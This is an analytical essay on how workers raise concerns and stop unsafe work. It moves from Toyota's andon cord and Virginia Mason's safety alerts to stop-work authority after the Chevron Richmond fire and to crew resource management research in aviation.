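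Even in the last row, calling costs half as much as letting the cars pass. If every real defect leads to a stop, a call costs 5 + 200*q* on average, and the threshold for calling rises only to 5/300, about 1.7%. The threshold for stopping depends much more on the size of the harm. If the harm were 20,000 instead of 500, an immediate stop would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect was above 1%, which is a good reason to let workers refuse dangerous work outright.

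Operations researchers have modelled similar choices. In *Mixed-model Sequencing with Stochastic Failures* (2023), a worker who cannot finish in time has the line stopped or hands the rest of the job to a spare worker. *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005), by Li and Blumenfeld of General Motors, compares lines with and without andon. They found that stopping to fix problems produces more good parts when repairs are quick, so a plant with slow repairs benefits less from the cord.

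The calculation uses the plant's costs, but the worker faces different consequences. She doesn't pay the 500 if a defect gets through, but everybody can see her workstation number on the board when she pulls the cord. Lean Blog argues that whether she pulls it again depends on how the supervisor reacts when she is wrong, perhaps twice in a row. If he sighs and walks off, she may well decide that a 10% chance of a defect isn't worth reporting.

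A call that is easy to make also needs a *responder*, the named person who must answer a worker's signal. In Flinchbaugh's account, a team leader supports six to ten workers. Lean Blog recounts that Taiichi Ohno, who led the development of Toyota's production system, was once asked how to write standard instructions for people who cannot know where the next problem will be. He answered that they should start moving once the andon flashes. Takehiko Harada, a former Toyota manager, warned against giving team leaders routine production work during quiet spells, because they would then be busy when somebody called. He wanted them to spend that time on the causes of earlier calls.

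### How often workers pull the cord

Schifferes (2007) wrote in *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report from Georgetown, that workers there pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Miller, citing the plant's online tour, gives 5,000 pulls a day. That is 25,000 in a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. Neither writer explains how the pulls were counted.

Smith, writing nearly three months before the BBC report, described a cord being pulled every few minutes somewhere in the factory. With two eight-hour shifts a day, 2,000 pulls a week is one every 2.4 minutes, and 5,000 a day is about one every 12 seconds. Smith's description therefore matches the BBC's figure, though the two reporters may have heard the number from the same people.

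The data from the Harvard case suggest the opposite. Georgetown built about 2,000 cars a day, and Flinchbaugh puts a typical assembly plant at 250 to 500 workstations. With 250 workstations, the plant would have done 500,000 jobs a day. At one stop for every 550 jobs, it would have had about 900 stops a day, or 4,500 a week. A line can't have more stops than pulls, so the BBC's figure looks too low unless the plant had cut its stops by more than half since the 1990s. The BBC's 2,000 may have been stops rather than pulls, since Schifferes describes a pull as stopping the line. That would reconcile most of the numbers, but it is a guess, and it assumes that Smith made the same mistake.

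The BBC's figure became famous because Schifferes compared it with the two cord pulls a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn. He attributed Ford's count to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers", but gave no source for that count either.

Toyota surely didn't have a thousand times as many problems as Ford. But the number of pulls depends on both trust and the number of problems, so it can't measure either alone. A plant with 1,000 problems whose workers signal 90% of them records 900 pulls, and so does a plant with 9,000 problems whose workers signal 10%. The count also depends on what the cord is for. Georgetown's workers pulled it when they fell behind, ran short of parts or wanted help of any kind, so a plant that reserved it for serious defects would record fewer pulls even with the same level of trust. If the count falls over a year, team leaders may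 have removed the causes of trouble, or workers may have stopped signaling it. To know which, managers would need a separate count of problems, for example from inspectors at the end of the line.

Still, two pulls a week is very few for a whole truck plant. If the number is right, Dearborn's workers were almost certainly letting problems pass or dealing with them in some other way.

### What happened at Dearborn

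Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, gave a more complicated account in a conversation reported in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. He said Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders who stayed off the line to answer calls, as Toyota does.

Then Ford's finance department compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a plant that built the same trucks without those team leaders. If the team leaders didn't prove their value in output and quality, Ford would eliminate the role. Liker also blamed the old system of bidding for jobs by seniority, and the long history of bad relations between managers and the shop floor. He thought the BBC was right about mistrust but should have kept asking why. He believed Dearborn's approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, though he added, "I can't prove that."

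His account is second-hand and gives no dates, so it can't show whether the threat to the team leaders came before or after workers stopped pulling the cord. But it does identify a weakness in how companies judge responders, which is that the accounts record their wages but not the defects they prevent. If workers rarely use the cord, perhaps because they doubt that the team leaders' jobs will last, the finance department can take that as proof that the team leaders aren't needed.

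### Alerts in a Seattle hospital

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, visited Toyota in Japan and decided to build something similar to the andon cord. One of them, Cathie Furman, saw a worker stop a line and noticed that the people who hurried over didn't shout. At her own hospital, a nurse who did the same could expect a scolding, and reports of mistakes usually sat on a shelf for months.

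The hospital created the patient safety alert, which any employee can raise, and made executives the responders. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* reports that only "significant" events qualified at first, and staff and executives spent so long arguing over what was significant that they were slow to fix anything. In February 2005 the hospital began to accept every concern about patients' safety or well-being and to sort the alerts by severity afterwards. About 1% are red, for the gravest events, 8% are orange, and 91% are yellow, which can be as minor as an outdated tuna sandwich. Staff no longer had to judge whether a problem was serious before reporting it, much as Toyota's workers can call for help without deciding to stop the line.

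A death in 2003 shows why that matters. A doctor prescribed 25 mg of a heart drug for a frail patient, the pharmacist read the handwriting as 75, and the patient died soon after taking it. When the doctor later showed the order to colleagues, about half read 25 and the rest read 75. The hospital's investigators concluded that the clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped the order, because it also contained an abbreviation that safety officials had warned against. A phone call to the doctor would have been enough, even if none of them knew the dose was wrong.

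The alerts have also helped staff to resist an instruction. A nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests that the protocol required before chemotherapy, but the doctor told her to start anyway. She rang the chief of cancer services, who backed her. The doctor then rang and abused her, so she reported that too, and the chief raised an alert about him. The hospital took him off duty while it investigated, and senior executives thanked her in person. However, her position was stronger than the laboratory technician's because she could point to the hospital's own protocol.

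By the end of 2014, staff were raising 879 alerts a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. With about 5,000 employees, staff each raised an alert roughly once every six months on average, so alerts were much rarer than cord pulls at Georgetown. In 2013, 80% of staff who answered a survey agreed that people speak up freely about threats to patients. Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015.

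The fall in claims is impressive, but the hospital was reorganising much of its other work along Toyota's lines in the same years, and there is no comparison with hospitals that had no alerts. *A critical review of the research literature on Six Sigma, Lean* found serious flaws, such as missing statistical tests or comparison groups, in most of the hospital studies of Toyota-style methods it examined. Other hospitals have copied less of the system. Lean Blog mentions "stop the line" schemes in which a worried nurse has to send an email or call a phone line that sometimes goes to voicemail.

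### A cord for programmers

*Andon Cords in Development Teams* (Ayers and Cohen, 2019) describes a trial at Excella, a consulting firm writing software for the US immigration service. Programmers on one team kept reporting each morning that they were "almost done", and raised difficulties only at scheduled meetings. From May 2018, anybody who was stuck could type "Andon" into the team's chat, which alerted everyone and set off a red light, Christmas lights and an inflatable dancing figure.

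In the first weeks, a piece of work took about three days. By July the programmers had stopped using the signal, and the time had risen to 11 days. They said they didn't want to admit to being stuck on something that looked simple, or to interrupt colleagues who were concentrating. So the team widened the rule to cover whenever somebody wanted the others' opinion, even on matters unrelated to programming. The programmers started using the signal again, and the time fell to two days.

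The reasons are more persuasive than the numbers, which come from one team with no comparison group. A run of hard tasks could have slowed the work and made people reluctant to interrupt each other. The team also stopped using the signal over the winter holidays. They revived it by giving people toy money for each pull and a trophy to the monthly winner, so a high count after that might only reflect someone trying to win the trophy.

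The wider project kept a separate signal, "code red", for failures such as an outage in the live system. Everybody stopped work when it went off, and those who weren't needed went back to their own tasks once the others understood the problem.

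## Stop-work authority

*Stop-work authority* lets any worker halt a task that looks unsafe before anyone else agrees that it is. Many employers also require workers to do so. The authority covers only danger, so a laboratory technician who thinks a 48-hour limit is wasteful couldn't use it. It also differs from Toyota's andon cord, which a worker pulls to ask for help and which stops the line only if help comes too late.

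Stop-work authority goes further than the legal right to refuse dangerous work. US federal law protects workers who refuse to do imminently dangerous tasks themselves, but according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, they don't get the same protection for stopping other people's work. A roofer can refuse to climb a cracked ladder, but if she orders a colleague off it, she depends mainly on her employer's policy for protection.

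### Steps and rules

Suppose a pipefitter sees a colleague working in a trench whose walls have no supports. Employers word the procedure differently, but it usually has five steps:

1. Stop: she tells him to climb out, and he does.
2. Notify: she tells the supervisor and anyone else at risk.
3. Investigate: the supervisor examines the trench with her, and perhaps with a safety specialist.
4. Correct: the crew supports the walls, and a qualified person checks them.
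5. Resume: somebody with the authority to do so restarts the work.

Who can restart the work matters, because a manager who can do so at once can undo the stop. A model procedure in the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) calls for workers, the union and management to agree before work resumes. The US rule for offshore drilling leaves the decision to the person with "ultimate work authority" on the rig or platform, who must record it in writing.

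That rule dates from 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone ordered to stop must do so immediately.

California's 2017 rule for oil refineries is more cautious about who may shut down a process. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm, and may recommend a shutdown. Only the operator in charge of the unit may carry out the shutdown, and the operator doesn't need management's permission. The employer must keep a record of every such recommendation and shutdown.

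### How workers stop a job

A writer for IRMI, a risk management publisher, met a safety manager who credited stop-work authority with improving his construction company's safety record. The manager couldn't recall anyone stopping work. He thought the policy had influenced how workers approached safety, and workers had told him about conversations they'd had with each other about it.

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It concludes that stopping work depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Some workers feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk, or doubted that colleagues would find them credible. Job security also mattered. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. However, focus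 groups record what people are willing to say in front of others, and they can't show how often workers stop.

Andrew Rae, who worked on that study, also co-wrote a reply to it from Griffith University in Australia, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021). The lead researcher spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews, ten operators in all. These crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually by returning them to the dispatchers with a note on what the next crew would need.

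In the cases the researcher observed, the crew lacked the best tools, needed more people, didn't have enough time left in the shift, or would have had to cut off many customers' water at a busy hour. One job was inside a rail corridor, where the rules required a railway observer. Nobody asked the operators to justify themselves, and they didn't think of most of these as safety decisions. Havinga and colleagues therefore argue that employers should worry less about making workers assertive and more about giving them another way to get the job done.

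The utility's safety checklists had much less effect. A crew that couldn't meet a requirement was supposed to cancel the job or get special permission, yet all but one of the crews said at least one checklist they filled in that day contained something impossible. Some ticked the impossible items, some left them blank and some put a cross. They all then did the work in much the same way, because the next crew would have faced the same requirement with the same tools. Ticking an item nobody had done created a false record, much as scanning a wristband barcode on a doorjamb did.

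The study by Havinga and colleagues is good evidence that people stop easily when somebody else can take over, but weaker evidence about how they respond to danger. It counted every job that a crew considered not finishing at the planned time with the usual people, which includes a lot of ordinary rescheduling. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the operators carried on. Workers at a refinery with a leaking pipe are in much the same position, because they can't hand the work to another refinery.

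### How often workers step in

The most widely quoted figure on how often workers intervene comes from the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. On average, they saw three unsafe acts a week and said they intervened in 39% of them. According to Drilling Contractor (2014), 97% said they had the authority to stop work, so lack of permission can't be the main reason they didn't intervene more often.

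When they held back, 25% said it was because the other person would become angry or defensive, and 19% because stepping in would make no difference. These reasons are close to the fear and futility that keep office workers quiet. Most respondents (82%) also said that other people usually act unsafely to avoid extra effort, but only 8% said this of themselves. A worker who steps in on that assumption may well sound as if she is calling her colleague lazy, which would explain some of the anger.

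The RAD Group ran the survey and uses the result on its website to sell training in how to intervene, so it benefits from a low figure. But people probably exaggerate how often they speak up, which would make the true figure even lower. Safety+Health reports that more than 60% of workers would not intervene, but the survey measured the share of unsafe acts in which workers intervened, not the share of workers who intervene. The result would be almost the same if every worker intervened two times out of five.

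### The Chevron Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe carrying oil at about 340°C. They could not isolate the pipe from the distillation column that fed it, so stopping the flow meant shutting down the whole crude oil unit. The unit kept running, with less oil going in, while firefighters pulled insulation off the pipe to look for the leak. The group continued even after vapour escaped and a flash fire followed.

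The pipe burst two hours after the leak was discovered. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived. Six people had minor injuries, and about 15,000 local residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The people at the scene did not know that corrosion had made the pipe too thin to hold a clamp.

Chevron's policy gave every worker at its Richmond refinery the authority to stop work. The *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), by the federal Chemical Safety Board, found that some workers had recommended a shutdown but nobody had invoked the authority. One employee said the decision belonged to the head operator, so "once I gave my opinion, I walked away". Another suggested stopping to reconsider, and a manager replied that this was an emergency. The employee gave up because he didn't want to "take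 any flack for stopping the job myself".

These workers voiced their objections and then complied, like a technician who discards a sample and complains about the rule. People at their refinery had successfully stopped jobs over missing protective equipment, skipped steps and bad weather. Stops like those delay one job, whereas this one would have shut down an entire unit.

The refinery had already had a warning in a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, in which 95% said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would do it. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who said that stopping work could get you in trouble rose from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The Chemical Safety Board treats both changes as statistically significant. The second is less certain, because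 only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. By a standard comparison of the two percentages, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

The Board concluded that stop-work authority is too informal for companies to rely on to prevent an accident. A worker who wants to stop a large operation has to contradict a group, and perhaps a direct order, during an emergency and after the other safeguards have failed. The Board recommended deciding in advance which conditions require a shutdown. Chevron has since written a protocol for leaks. Staff clear the area, and operators, engineers and inspectors meet in a safe place to answer set questions about the leak's cause, temperature and toxicity. The protocol also describes leaks that require a shutdown, which the Board says would now include one like the 2012 leak.

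Rules of this kind cover only accidents that somebody has foreseen. Before the fire, the refinery had instructions for oil spills and hydrogen sulfide but none for this sort of leak. Workers still need a way to stop work in situations the rules don't cover. The Board has supported making stop-work authority a legal requirement at plants with highly hazardous chemicals.

### Who has to prove the danger

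The person who stops a job usually has to explain why it is dangerous, while nobody has to prove that it is safe to continue. The offshore rule makes a stop even harder to justify because it requires an *imminent* danger. A drilling rig has several barriers against a blowout, and losing one may not put anybody in immediate danger. According to the United Steelworkers, the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), on the Deepwater Horizon accident, argued that the loss of a critical barrier should be enough to justify a stop.

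If the criteria are set in advance, a worker only has to show that a leak is on the list. The union proposes arbitration for cases that no list settles. Under its contract with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, an employee who disagrees with the company about a danger stays off the job until an arbitrator rules. The union's model contract also protects workers from losing pay or being disciplined for stopping work, even if the danger turns out not to exist.

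Arbitration is much better suited to a dispute over one person's task than to a leak that could become a rupture within hours. The union seems to recognise this, since under its model procedure a worker can halt a job herself, but if she wants to stop a whole facility operation, she is to recommend that to a supervisor.

### Waiting for somebody else

Several people at Richmond were uneasy, but each could leave the decision to somebody else. People are less likely to act when others are present, which psychologists call the *bystander effect*. IRMI's article describes an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané in which 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were alone, but about 40% did when others were there. Coworkers know each other and may share a supervisor, so the size of the effect could be quite different at work.

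A simple model shows why a larger group can be less safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a job costs a worker 10 in goodwill, and that if nobody stops it, the accident costs everyone present 40. A worker on her own will stop the job. In a group, she would rather somebody else did it. Stopping costs her 10 for certain, while waiting costs her 40 multiplied by the chance that all the others wait too. If everybody reasons in the same way, the group settles where the two costs are equal, so that the chance of all the others waiting is 10/40, or 25%. With *n* workers who each stop the job with probability *p*, this means

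(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup> = 0.25

The chance that nobody at all stops the job is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Workers present | Chance that a given worker stops the job | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 19 | 7% | 23% |

In the model, reducing the burden of stopping work from 10 to 2 lowers the chance that nobody in a group of 19 stops it from 23% to 4%. Making one person responsible also removes the problem in the model, because that person can no longer expect someone else to act. California's rule partly does this by giving the operator in charge the power to shut down the unit.

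The model assumes that everybody recognises the danger. But people also judge whether there is danger by watching each other, and a group of privately worried workers can look calm. The Richmond employee who gave up arguing said that everybody seemed to agree the job had to be done. A named decision-maker may make the same mistake unless somebody asks each person for an opinion.

### Workers whom a client can replace

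A contractor's employee takes a larger risk by stopping a job, because the client can hire another firm next time. Some policies also leave contractors out. In 2007, a fire in a tunnel at an Xcel Energy hydroelectric plant in Colorado killed five workers from a painting contractor. The contract had given Xcel's employees the authority to stop unsafe work in the tunnel but had not given it to the painters working there.

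California's refinery rule addresses the second problem by explicitly covering contractors' employees. It also lets them report hazards anonymously and requires a written reply within 30 days. The United Steelworkers want managers to resolve an objection before giving the job to someone more willing, so that they can't get around it. Neither measure requires a client to rehire a contractor, so a painter may still reasonably keep quiet.

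### A right or a duty

The union wants stop-work authority to be a right and objects to policies that make it an obligation. After a fire killed four workers at the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, managers said workers should have stopped the job. A duty to stop makes it easier to blame workers in this way. In its Deepwater Horizon investigation, the Board warned that workers might ignore hazards to avoid being at fault later. Under British offshore rules, a safety representative's powers impose no duty. Under Norwegian law, the representative is not liable for losses caused by a stop.

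The Board had also recommended stronger protection from retaliation for offshore workers, but its members voted 3–1 in November 2017 to withdraw the recommendations, according to *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (Barab, 2017).

Oil companies say they support stop-work authority. The American Petroleum Institute, their main US trade association, considers it a matter of each company's safety culture and says all workers in the industry already have it. Some safety managers share the union's worry about blame. Eric Bertolet of the industrial contractor TOPCOR told Safety+Health that "we shouldn't provide unsafe work" and that the policy can shift responsibility inappropriately.

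In California, a 2026 bill sponsored by the union would put the refinery rule's stop-work procedures into statute, and the state Senate passed it 30 to 9 in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026). The Western States Petroleum Association calls the bill largely redundant and says it would override a 2024 settlement of the industry's lawsuits against the rule, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026). The association objects mainly to letting unions choose which employees take part in safety planning, rather than to the stop-work procedures.

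Richmond shows that a company policy can fail when it is most needed, but the California rule might not have changed the outcome. An uneasy firefighter could still only have recommended a shutdown and left the decision to the operator. But the rule would have required Chevron to record the recommendation, and the operator could have acted on it without asking a manager.

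## Crew resource management in aviation

At the Richmond refinery, workers who had doubts about the job raised them once and then gave way. Airlines have been working on this problem for more than forty years. *Crew resource management* (CRM) is teamwork training for aircrew that, among other things, teaches junior crew members to persist when a captain seems to be making a mistake and teaches captains to listen. A first officer, the second pilot, can hardly deviate silently with the captain sitting within arm's reach, so the research on aircrew is mostly about crew members who stay silent and captains who dismiss objections.

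### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. As the KLM aircraft gathered speed, its flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, said emphatically that it was, and nobody raised the question again. The collision killed 583 people.

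In December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the crew dealt with a landing gear fault. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) quote what the crew said about fuel in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*. When the captain asked for figures based on another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer answered, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." Somebody said "Right", and they kept circling. About 25 minutes later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

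The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, recommended assertiveness training for junior crew. NASA held a conference on the problem in 1979, and United Airlines soon started one of the first crew resource management (CRM) courses. Both flight engineers had spoken up, so the courses had to teach junior crew how to raise a concern a second time and captains how to respond.

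### A challenge in four steps

CRM courses commonly teach a graded challenge, in which each statement is firmer than the last. One version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and take over.

*Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Ute Fischer's report on experiments run with Judith Orasanu of NASA, describes an aircraft cruising at 31,000 feet in cloud and moderate turbulence. The first officer sees heavy rain on the radar 25 miles ahead, but the captain, who is flying, holds his course. At Mach 0.73, or about seven miles a minute, they will reach the storm in three and a half minutes.

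In this invented exchange, the captain answers the first question with "Yeah" and the second remark with "We'll be fine". He doesn't answer the third. The table also shows how far away the storm is at each step, depending on how long the first officer waits between steps.

| Step | What the first officer says | Miles left, waiting a minute each time | Miles left, waiting 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
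| Probe | "Have you seen the weather ahead?" | 25 | 25 |
| Alert | "That storm is on our track. I think we need to turn right." | 18 | 23 |
| Challenge | "Captain, we're about to fly into a thunderstorm. Turn right 30 degrees now." | 11 | 20 |
| Take over | "I have control." She turns the aircraft. | 4 | 18 |

The probe is about as easy as pulling Toyota's cord. If the captain has already asked air traffic control for a turn, he can say so, and nobody loses face. If he doesn't respond to the challenge, the first officer learns that he may be ill, or too absorbed in something else to hear her. The script also lets her challenge him without seeming rude, because she is following a procedure that he has learned too. But if she is polite and leaves a minute between steps, the aircraft will have covered most of the distance before she acts.

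*Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that collects material on silence in aviation, gives a different wording. The first officer says she is "concerned", then that she is "uncomfortable", then that the situation is unsafe. If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer has to take over. Under the shorter *two-challenge rule*, the junior crew member acts after two challenges without a proper answer.

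### Why hints fail

On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed into the Potomac River after taking off from Washington with snow and ice on the aircraft and a frozen sensor that gave a false reading of engine power. The first officer had mentioned the danger repeatedly but never told the captain to stop. While they waited on the ground, he pointed out the icicles on another aircraft and called de-icing "a losing battle". During the take-off run, he said the engine readings weren't right. When the captain said they were, the first officer disagreed, but seven seconds later he said, "Ah, maybe it is."

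Linguists call this kind of softening *mitigation*. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. Goguen and colleagues coded 1,725 utterances from the recordings of eight accidents, including Portland and Air Florida. Crew members softened requests to their superiors more than those to their subordinates. Of the 62 suggestions that needed the captain's approval, the ones he didn't approve were softer on average. Crews were also more likely to drop a new topic if the speaker had raised it softly.

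These results fit the idea that captains miss softened warnings, but they don't prove it. People also soften suggestions they are unsure of, and a captain may turn those down because they are worse. The 62 cases come from only eight crews, so one or two difficult captains could account for much of the pattern.

Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 American pilots eight written incidents, including the storm, and asked them to write word for word what they would say to the pilot who was making the mistake. Captains mostly gave commands ("Turn 30° right"). First officers mostly gave hints ("That return at 25 miles looks mean"), which mention a problem but leave the captain to work out what to do. In the more dangerous incidents, first officers increased their use of direct requests from 24% to 47%, but hints were still their most common choice. When the danger was high and the captain's mistake was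 also embarrassing, they hinted even more.

According to Fischer, a hint can fail either because the captain takes it as a passing remark or because he understands it but mistakes the speaker's politeness for doubt.

However, captains in a second experiment rated hints from a first officer as more effective than commands. The 63 pilots in this experiment imagined that they had made the mistakes themselves and rated various ways of correcting them. But the captains had just read a description of the mistake, so they knew exactly what each hint was about, and a captain on a real flight may not. The top rating was also meant for remarks that suited the problem *while keeping a good mood in the crew*, so tact counted towards effectiveness by definition.

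Captains and first officers both gave the highest ratings to wording that named an action and presented it as the crew's shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now." Pilots also rated requests higher when they came with a reason, and didn't find them blunter. A first officer could therefore make a request much clearer than a hint without giving her captain orders.

Hinting is easier to justify in hospitals, where the patient may be listening. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician made deliberate errors in 13 simulated emergencies, and junior staff mostly responded with indirect challenges. Cancer care staff in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* described using questions and gestures to alert a colleague in front of a patient, though the colleague didn't always notice. Pilots don't have this reason to hint, because the cockpit door separates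 them from their passengers.

### Who keeps quiet, and about what

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at one European airline, after decades of CRM training in the industry. On average, they reported staying silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up about safety.

The average combines very different rates for different crew roles. According to figures reproduced in *Speaking Up?*, captains said they spoke up 87% of the time and flight attendants 58%, but first officers only 31% and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, only 28%. The captains' figure is unsurprising because they have no superior on board. The first officers' low figure is worrying because they are best placed to catch a captain's mistake.

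Each person also recalled one occasion when they had kept quiet and gave their reasons, often more than one:

| Reason for silence | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Speaking up would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
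| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

Flight crews stay silent out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile, as office and hospital workers do, but the balance between these reasons varies by rank. A promise not to punish people who speak up would address flight attendants' main worry. It would do much less for first officers, who mainly fear souring their relationship with the captain they have to sit beside for hours. Pursers would probably benefit more from a clear rule that safety comes before punctuality.

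The answers depend on memory and candour. According to HuffPost, the researchers ran the survey online and contacted staff by company e-mail, so some employees may have been wary of admitting that they had kept quiet about a danger.

### What the cockpit recordings show

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, used transcripts of cockpit recordings to avoid relying on people's memories. The 172 transcripts came from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that together killed about 11,000 people. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked each turn in which somebody raised a hazard. They then checked the next three turns to see whether others acted, agreed, disagreed or ignored the speaker.

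Somebody voiced a concern in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of Air India flight 182. In 82 accidents the crew responded well to every concern, but in 33 the crew repeatedly listened poorly. Crews listened less to junior members than to captains.

Speaking plainly did not always prevent a crash. Before Kalitta flight 808 stalled and crashed, a flight engineer twice warned about the falling airspeed, the second time with "keep your airspeed up". The others were busy looking for a strobe light near the runway. In other cases the captain listened and the aircraft still crashed. The first officer of SAS flight 751 asked to return to the airport, but the engines had already taken in ice.

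Bienefeld and Grote found silence in half of the episodes, while Noort and colleagues found that someone spoke up in nearly every accident. These results are compatible because the first study measured how often a person who could have spoken did so, and the second measured whether anyone in the cockpit raised a hazard at least once. If a crew has seven separate worries during a flight and voices each independently with a probability of one half, the chance that they voice at least one is 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99%, which is almost exactly the share in the recordings. A first officer who mentions one worry and keeps quiet about two would count as mostly silent in the survey but as having spoken up in the transcript.

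Two-thirds of the survey respondents were cabin crew, whom the analysis of the recordings left out. The survey also covered everyday flying, whereas the recordings come from flights on which people had good reason to fear for their lives. Recordings also can't capture worries that nobody mentioned.

The larger limitation is that every flight in the sample crashed or came close. The airlines protect recordings from ordinary flights and near misses, so Noort and colleagues had nothing to compare the accidents with. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose 1,000 flights run into danger and somebody speaks up on each one. The crash rate is 5% when the captain listens and 50% when he doesn't. Training then raises the number of captains who listen from 600 to 900.

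| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes where the captain listened | 30 | 45 |
| Crashes where he didn't | 200 | 50 |
| All crashes | 230 | 95 |
| Share of crashes where he listened | 13% | 47% |

Before the training, 270 flights had already avoided a crash because someone listened when a crew member spoke up. None of those flights left a transcript, so the transcripts researchers have can't show how often speaking up works. They all come from crashes, and somebody spoke up in every one. That is good evidence that speaking up often isn't enough, but it also makes speaking up look less useful than it is.

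The same caution applies to changes over time. Noort and colleagues took 1981 as the approximate start of CRM, although airlines adopted it at different times. In later accidents crews listened better, but concerns made up a smaller share of what they said. The researchers suggest that first officers have less need to repeat themselves when the captain listens the first time. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with their finding that transcripts with poor listening also contained less speaking up. Other possible explanations are that the sample excluded flights on which a warning prevented an accident, or that many cockpits lost their flight engineer, leaving one fewer person to object.

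Both changes were concentrated in airlines from countries with low *power distance*, a measure of how readily people accept unequal power. In countries with high power distance, juniors voiced fewer concerns. Captains there listened no worse, so poor listening alone can't explain the juniors' reluctance.

### Tests of speaking-up training

Hospitals borrowed these methods from aviation, and researchers have tested them in simulated surgery. Trainee anaesthetists learned a version of the two-challenge rule that combines a statement of concern with a question, such as "The pressure is falling and I'm worried that she's bleeding. How do you see it?" *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that they then challenged other doctors more often and more effectively.

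*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) compares two studies in which anaesthetists attended a workshop on speaking up and faced simulated situations that called for it. Pian-Smith and colleagues found an improvement, but a later trial by Raemer and colleagues found no significant change, and only 25% of its participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. Pian-Smith's team was still disappointed by the scores, even though it had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up, which staff aren't told in real operations.

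The review covers 14 attempts to get healthcare staff to speak up or feel safe doing so, with mixed results. In one, nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected and supported speaking up, then discussed the barriers and made plans. Their scores for speaking up rose, while those of a comparison group did not. In another, junior doctors watched senior doctors describe how they had struggled to assert themselves when they were new, but the juniors' behaviour in simulated consultations did not significantly improve. O'Donovan and McAuliffe criticise the lack of objective measures in most of the studies and doubt that teaching alone can change such ingrained habits.

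A more recent approach changes the work itself by having the team hold a short briefing during the operation. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* compares operations before and after surgical teams adopted these briefings. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff found it easier to speak up afterwards. Surgical residents didn't, but their scores were already high. The gains were small, with every group's average between 5.8 and 6.3 on a seven-point scale, and the scores measure how easy people felt it was to speak up rather than whether they did. Anaesthesia and circulating staff also found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when a warning probably matters most.

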